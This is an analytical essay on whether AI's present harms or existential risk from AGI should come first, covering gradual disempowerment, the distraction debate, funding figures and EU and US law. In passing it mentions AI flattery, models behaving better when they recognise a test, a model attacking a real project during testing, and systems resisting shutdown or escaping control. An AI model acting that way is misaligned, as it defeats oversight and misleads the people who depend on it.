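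This can happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI to support people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. In the milder outcome, people stay well off but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

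Present evidence of people giving up control to AI is much more limited. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

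Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had given feedback on. The cause is uncertain, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more highly than average, so training on ratings could make the problem worse, as it apparently did with GPT-4o's flattery. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured. For example, some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, but they were still able to write their own.

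The three accounts differ as follows:

| | Accumulative risk | Existential risk factor | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the damage happens | Disruptions weaken society until a shock makes it collapse | AI makes another danger more likely or harder to handle | AI replaces people, and institutions stop serving them |
| How advanced the AI must be | Capable and in use everywhere, but not superintelligent | Systems of 2022 and their near successors | Able to replace people in almost every role |
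| Whether it needs a final disaster | Yes | Usually | No |
| What humanity loses | A functioning civilisation | Depends on the other danger | Control over the economy, culture and the state |

AI that can replace people in almost every role would be AGI. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a way AGI could go wrong without a sudden takeover. It is a reason to work on today's harms only if that work helps people keep their influence later.

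### One chain, link by link

In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi and colleagues propose that present violations of human rights erode democracy, that weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and that humanity is then unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as one through misaligned AI.

The evidence for these links is uneven. AI has contributed to serious rights violations, but these violations don't always erode democracy. After the Dutch benefits scandal, for instance, parliament investigated and the government resigned. Whether governments fail to act also depends on the threat. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay published in July 2026 on the blog Windows on Theory, contrasts governments' quick reaction to COVID-19 with their slow reaction to climate change.

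Like Carlsmith's six-step argument about power-seeking AI, this chain gets weaker with every link. The following probabilities are invented, and the chain starts from rights violations that are already happening:

| What has to happen next | Chance, if everything before it has happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy erodes in several major countries | 30% | 30% |
| These countries fail to cooperate on global dangers | 40% | 12% |
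| A grave threat arrives during this period | 20% | 2.4% |
| It causes a global disaster that cooperation would have prevented | 20% | 0.48% |
| Humanity never recovers | 5% | 0.024% |

The final risk is about one in 4,200, and AI isn't responsible for all of it. If democracy had a 20% chance of eroding in these countries without AI, then AI adds only a third of this risk, or 0.008%. However, Carlsmith's argument has just as many steps, so the number of steps alone is not a reason to put AGI first.

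There may also be several such chains. Ten separate ones would bring the total risk to about 0.24%, but chains that share links add less. If five harms from AI each had an independent 30% chance of eroding democracy, the chance that at least one would do so would be 83%. The final risk would rise only from 0.024% to 0.067%, because the later steps would be as unlikely as before.

Feedback could make a much bigger difference. If harms reinforced one another enough to double every probability in the middle column, the final risk would be 32 times as high, at 0.77%. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on such reinforcement, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

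The July essay describes a "hot mess", in which many problems combine to cause a disaster, though none would be catastrophic alone. It compares this to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In one version, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres, so companies reserve scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government keeps new models from the public. The United States and China then race in secret until one of them believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

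That exact sequence is very unlikely, but a great many combinations of this sort are possible. The essay's author, who is optimistic overall, guesses that one of them will be the cause if the transition to AGI goes badly. The First World War is a better example of how a disaster starts than of a permanent loss, since the countries that fought it recovered.

A longtermist would also want to know how much a programme could reduce the risk. Suppose a programme that protects elections from AI-made disinformation cuts the chance of democratic erosion by a hundredth, from 30% to 29.7%. The final risk then falls by 0.00024 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction from a safety programme that cuts a 1% risk of extinction from AGI by a thousandth. But if feedback has raised the final risk to 0.77%, cutting it by a hundredth gives a reduction nearly eight times as large as the safety programme's.

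### What could make the loss permanent

The last step in the chain, from disaster to permanent loss, is the hardest to establish. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. But these states still needed people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet their basic needs would eventually collapse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and workers in creative industries have more recently gone on strike over AI. Countries also differ in how well they can cope, and the European Union's stronger social protections might absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere. These differences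 make a worldwide collapse less likely, and a region that escaped could help the others recover.

But resistance doesn't always work. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and Jedlička notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias. If humanity had ever failed to recover from a global disaster, there might be nobody left to study the failure, so a long record of recoveries is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

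Kasirzadeh answers the point about past recoveries by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. Interconnection helps explain how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Societies reopened after the pandemic, and trade routes that spread a crisis can also carry food and medicine.

A permanent loss is more plausible if AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* warns of AI officials who would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. If AI also replaced soldiers and workers, rulers would no longer have to fear a mutiny or a general strike. Existing AI can help a government watch its citizens, but it can't yet do all the work a state depends on.

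Present harms could still matter to a longtermist if they weakened people's ability to prevent such a future. That would be a reason to protect elections, courts and a free press, but not to put every present harm ahead of AGI. A tool that undresses children in photos does terrible harm, but probably has little effect on whether humanity keeps control of its future. A surveillance system that lets a government quietly identify its critics might have a larger effect, even if it injures fewer people today.

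### Whether "existential" is the right word

Critics may object that this stretches the word "existential". Past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and almost any social problem might contribute to some future disaster. If every such problem counts as an existential risk, the term no longer helps anyone decide what to do first.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on how bad and how lasting the outcome is, not on how quickly it arrives. A slow process that ends in permanent ruin is therefore an existential risk in the ordinary sense. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of harm from AI to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

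But harm can accumulate without becoming existential. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a chatbot that keeps validating a user's belief that other people can't be trusted, until the user finds it hard to consider any other view. Each answer could pass a safety test. Li and colleagues argue that people neglect such harms because there is no dramatic event to notice, the cause is hard to identify, and measuring the effects requires repeated observations. They want these harms to receive sustained attention but don't claim they are as severe as existential threats.

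Kasirzadeh also suggests a weaker version of the hypothesis, accumulative catastrophic risk, which is easier to defend because it doesn't require permanent damage. But if humanity can recover, most of the far future remains intact, and longtermists lose their main reason to give this risk special weight.

The milder form of gradual disempowerment is harder to classify, because people might live comfortably forever without any real say in how the world is run. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential. Sienicki and Sienicki also count a permanent loss of influence as existential, even if people prosper, but stress that delegating decisions to AI isn't enough to qualify, because people may still be able to take them back. Someone who cares only about welfare may see little wrong with this future, while someone who values self-government may consider it a catastrophe.

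## Whether the two priorities compete for attention, money and law

Protecting elections and courts might serve both people who fear AGI and people who want present harms to come first. Premise 5 of the near-term argument implies that such overlap is small, because effort is limited and the two concerns compete for it. If the premise is wrong, governments and donors can do more about both, and it matters less which comes first.

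### The distraction argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the distraction argument from the media and restated it as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects listed in the table below. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows logically, so a critic has to show that a premise is false.

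For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues consider whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone:

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, as money could support work on both |
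| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Partly. They are prominent, but so are academics and campaigners | Probably not. Their power and money explain it better | It could |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not | Doubtful | In principle |

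The best evidence offered by those who reject the distraction argument concerns legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If concern about catastrophic risks were distracting from present harms, we would expect the opposite.

The evidence about companies is weaker. Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. This shows that a company will respond to a present embarrassment, but it is little evidence of what the company's lobbyists tell ministers in private. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "AI safety" comes to mean only future catastrophe, developers will be able to talk about safety while they resist effective regulation.

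Critics also don't need to show all four effects. If politicians neglected current harms because they feared AGI, that alone would be a serious distraction, whatever happened to investment. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data could make today's chatbots fairer but might do nothing to stop a future system from escaping control.

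### What headlines do to people's concerns

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public in three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics.

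The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase could be chance. In the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

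The second experiment, with 1,500 people in the US and 1,500 in the UK, is harder to interpret. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with distraction, but they also tended to rate those harms as more likely.

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects existed, the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false alarms on average. After they corrected for this, the probability of seeing such a large drop by chance was 5.1%, just above the threshold. The third experiment was larger, with 4,800 people, and found no drop. The results therefore show no consistent sign of distraction, which is a slightly weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

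The experiments measured how people felt just after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without having to rank them, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Freire and colleagues similarly argue that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

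### What happened after 2023

Talk of extinction from AI became much more common in the spring of 2023, and what governments did next is a rough test of whether it displaced other concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The UK's AI Safety Summit the following month better fits the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to those problems.

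Public interest in present harms also persisted. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" increased after the spring of 2023, and several prominent critics of existential-risk talk gained Twitter followers faster than before. Copyright may be an exception. Searches for it rose overall but, after adjusting for general interest in AI, tended to be lower when interest in existential risk was high. None of this can show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

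Air pollution and climate change are a similar pair of priorities in environmental policy. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet climate change often gets more attention at international meetings. Air pollution's share of deaths has fallen over the past three decades, though not in the poorest countries. It might have fallen faster without the focus on climate, so the decline doesn't show whether that focus drew attention away from air pollution.

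Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the May 2023 reply to the extinction statement, has since said he was wrong about the argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. He doesn't think this has happened in public policy either, because campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

Whether the two priorities compete may not matter much, because the argument about distraction is largely an argument about the size of the risk from AGI. If AGI has a real chance of killing everyone, it deserves attention even if other problems get less. Attention to a negligible risk is wasted even when it takes nothing from other problems. But forecasts range so widely that many decision-makers will have to act without knowing who is correct. If they can take precautions against AGI without giving up much work on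 present harms, that is useful for them to know.

### Which messages move people

Attention may also flow the other way, from present harms to more distant ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wanted to find better ways to mobilise the public on AI risks, including extinction.

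A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six themes.

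This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants could worry about everything at once. It shows which messages are stronger than others, but not whether any of them would get someone to sign a petition. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as most compelling about as often as they chose them as least compelling.

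Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for wider regulation. If this works, concern about present harms will help people who worry about AGI. But politicians may do only what voters ask for. A law that keeps children away from companion chatbots would do nothing to contain a dangerous model inside a laboratory. Concern about jobs may not even lead to a law, because people in the focus groups often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

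### Who pays for what

Donors now give far more to work on catastrophic risks from AI than they did two years ago. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

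The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, lists what 13 funders expect to give this year. The amounts add up to about $1.85 billion, though many are estimates and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers AI's impact on young people as well as biological and cyber threats, so some of that money may go to present harms.

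There is no equally thorough list for work on present harms. The biggest commitment on record is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The main figures count different things:

| Funding | Amount | What it counts |
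|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| All 13 funders on Manifund's list, 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Expected grants, with some counted twice |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | The ten foundations' own grants plus a shared fund |
| Humanity AI's first shared grants | Over $18 million | $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million for an open call |

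Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year, so the funders on Manifund's list expect to give about 18 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out other foundations, as well as universities, trade unions and public regulators that deal with discrimination or fraud, many of which don't label their work as AI. Some of the coalition members' grants might have gone ahead without it, so the $100 million may not all be new money. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* gives a clearer picture of new money, but only for the shared fund.

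The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes $50 million for community groups and another $50 million committed for 2026. Some of this money pays for organisations to use AI, so the total doesn't measure spending on AI's harms.

Even a large gap in funding wouldn't prove that one cause takes money from the other, because that depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the big safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time. Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals this year. If it gave less to AI safety, that money might well go to malaria nets instead of audits of welfare software.

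Some groups that work on present harms have also found it easier to raise money since 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Such grants are evidence against the fear that attention to existential risk would quickly take funds from work on present harms, though they might have been larger without that attention.

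The two priorities are more likely to compete for donors who haven't yet chosen a cause. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money in the fields it supports. A newly rich engineer who wants to do something about AI might fund work on either present harms or AGI risk, and the first persuasive adviser could determine which.

### Europe's delay and its new ban

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems are the most relevant to the harms that presentists describe. They cover AI used in employment, education, essential services, policing, justice and border control, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They would govern, for example, software that helps decide who receives state benefits.

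These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amendment that delayed most of them to December 2027, and delayed those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws to August 2028. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) notes that this gives companies up to 16 extra months.

Meanwhile, JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that stronger oversight of general-purpose models went ahead in August 2026. These are the models that people who fear AGI worry about most. At first sight, this fits the distraction argument, because rules for the most advanced AI arrived on schedule while people applying for jobs or benefits wait longer for protection.

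Fear of AGI is a poor explanation for the delay. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the change as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, places it among ten packages that simplify laws, including those on farming, chemicals and cars, which have nothing to do with AGI.

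Companies were also concerned about the August date because they lacked the technical standards and guidance they needed to comply, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Industry pressure is therefore a more plausible cause of the delay than attention to AGI, and it fits the official emphasis on competitiveness. How much the lobbying mattered is uncertain, because a government might postpone rules when the standards are missing, even if no company asked.

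The same amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the images spread on X. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that separate rules, which took effect in August, require chatbots to tell users they are dealing with AI and deepfakes to be labelled.

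European lawmakers evidently can act quickly on a present harm. The contrast within this one law suggests that competition between different present harms may matter as much as competition with AGI. Lawmakers can more easily postpone action on hiring software, because a rejected applicant may never know that software was involved, whereas anyone can see what is wrong with a fake nude picture of a child.

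### American laws and proposals

Politicians in the United States have often worked on both kinds of risk at once. In autumn 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Within weeks it also passed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

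Similarly, in September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government test the most advanced models before companies deploy them. The next month they proposed a ban on AI companions for children. Proposing a bill takes a senator little effort, so this is weak evidence about what happens when time in Congress runs short. But it does show that politicians interested in frontier models can also care about chatbots that harm teenagers.

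Industry opposition can hold back both priorities. Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, arguing that it could burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation. European officials later gave similar reasons for delaying rules on present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to new American political committees that aim to elect opponents of AI regulation, which could set back both presentists and futurists if they succeed.

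### Measures that serve both aims

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that rules for today's AI can lay the groundwork for rules on more advanced systems, because it is easier to amend a law than to write a new one. They give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One exercise can show whether the model produces abusive text, how easily people can manipulate it and whether it gives out dangerous information.

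Liability could also serve both aims, because a company that has to pay for even part of the harm may wait. It works best when a victim can identify the company and prove the damage, as a family might after a chatbot contributed to a death. It is much weaker against extinction, because no one would survive to sue. Even a disaster that killed a million people would cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit can't fully reflect the danger.

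Outside audits would help welfare claimants if auditors could compare how often software wrongly accuses people from different ethnic groups. Auditors of an advanced model might instead test whether it helps people make weapons or tries to avoid shutdown. The two jobs require different experts, but both depend on a legal right to examine systems that their owners would rather keep private. An audit can still miss harm that comes from how officials use the software, or problems that are hidden because a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

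A duty to report incidents would make companies look for harm they now overlook. If the law had required OpenAI to count its users' mental health crises in 2025, the company might have noticed a pattern sooner. The same reporting system could collect near misses, such as a model attacking a real project during a test. The reporting threshold matters greatly, because a law that covers only incidents with dozens of deaths would miss almost every harm to individual users.

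Staged release means giving a product to a small group first and expanding access only if the results are good. This limits the damage from common faults and leaves time to correct them, but rare harms and changes in a society's behaviour may still appear only after wide release. Staged release also does not protect against a system that escapes control before its developer releases it, so laboratories would need separate rules for models they use internally.

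### Choices that divide the two camps

People with the right skills may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and its field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A good machine-learning engineer can't spend the same week auditing a benefits system and studying how to contain an advanced model. But many of the necessary skills aren't interchangeable. Facebook, for example, needed moderators who could read Burmese, and hiring them would not have taken anyone away from AGI research.

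Research budgets also force choices, though rarely between everything and nothing. Suppose a government has $3 million and that, with invented figures, each million spent on the same problem does less good than the last:

| | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of public software | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Research on containing AGI | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The total benefit is 17 if the government spends all its money on audits and 14 if it spends it all on AGI. The best split is two million on audits and one million on AGI, which gives a total of 23. The two uses of money compete, but this is a reason to divide the budget rather than abandon one of the problems. The answer would change if research on AGI had to reach a certain size before it achieved anything. The calculation also assumes that someone can compare the benefits.

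The two priorities conflict more sharply over the open publication of models. When a developer publishes the trained model itself, anyone can run and modify it. A university could adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, and independent researchers could study its biases. Open publication also makes people less dependent on a few powerful firms. For these reasons, many people who work on present harms favour it.

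A developer can't recall an openly released model once others have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. That alarms people who worry about catastrophic misuse or a system that nobody can shut down. It also divides people who work on present harms, because users can adapt an open image generator to a local culture but can just as easily modify it to undress people in photos. One compromise would be to publish weaker models freely and restrict the most dangerous ones, but someone would have to decide which models are too dangerous.

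### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Large organisations already manage very different risks at the same time. A chemical company may have to prevent a spill this week while it prepares for climate policies that could end its business in 20 years. Its managers judge how likely and how serious each risk is, match their effort to the size of the risk and check that measures for different risks don't work against one another. They might reduce a risk, insure against it, stop the activity that causes it or accept it for now.

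AI policy could work in a similar way. A government might act at once on biased software, require precautions against losing control of AI, and revisit both decisions as evidence arrives. The two camps could then argue about particular risks instead of each other's motives. But they would still disagree about the probabilities, and some critics regard the choice of what to measure as itself political. Society also has fewer options than a company because it can't insure itself against extinction.

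In 2021, the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested a way round some of these disagreements, borrowing from law the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. A trade union that fears unfair dismissals and a researcher who fears a rogue AGI could both back a law on independent audits without accepting each other's view of the future.

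Such an alliance may be hard to form. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype, has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and regards them as powerful latecomers who ignored earlier warnings. An agreement can also break down when officials put it into practice. After winning their law, the union and the researcher would still have to agree on whether auditors should start with the software that ranks job applicants or with the next frontier model.
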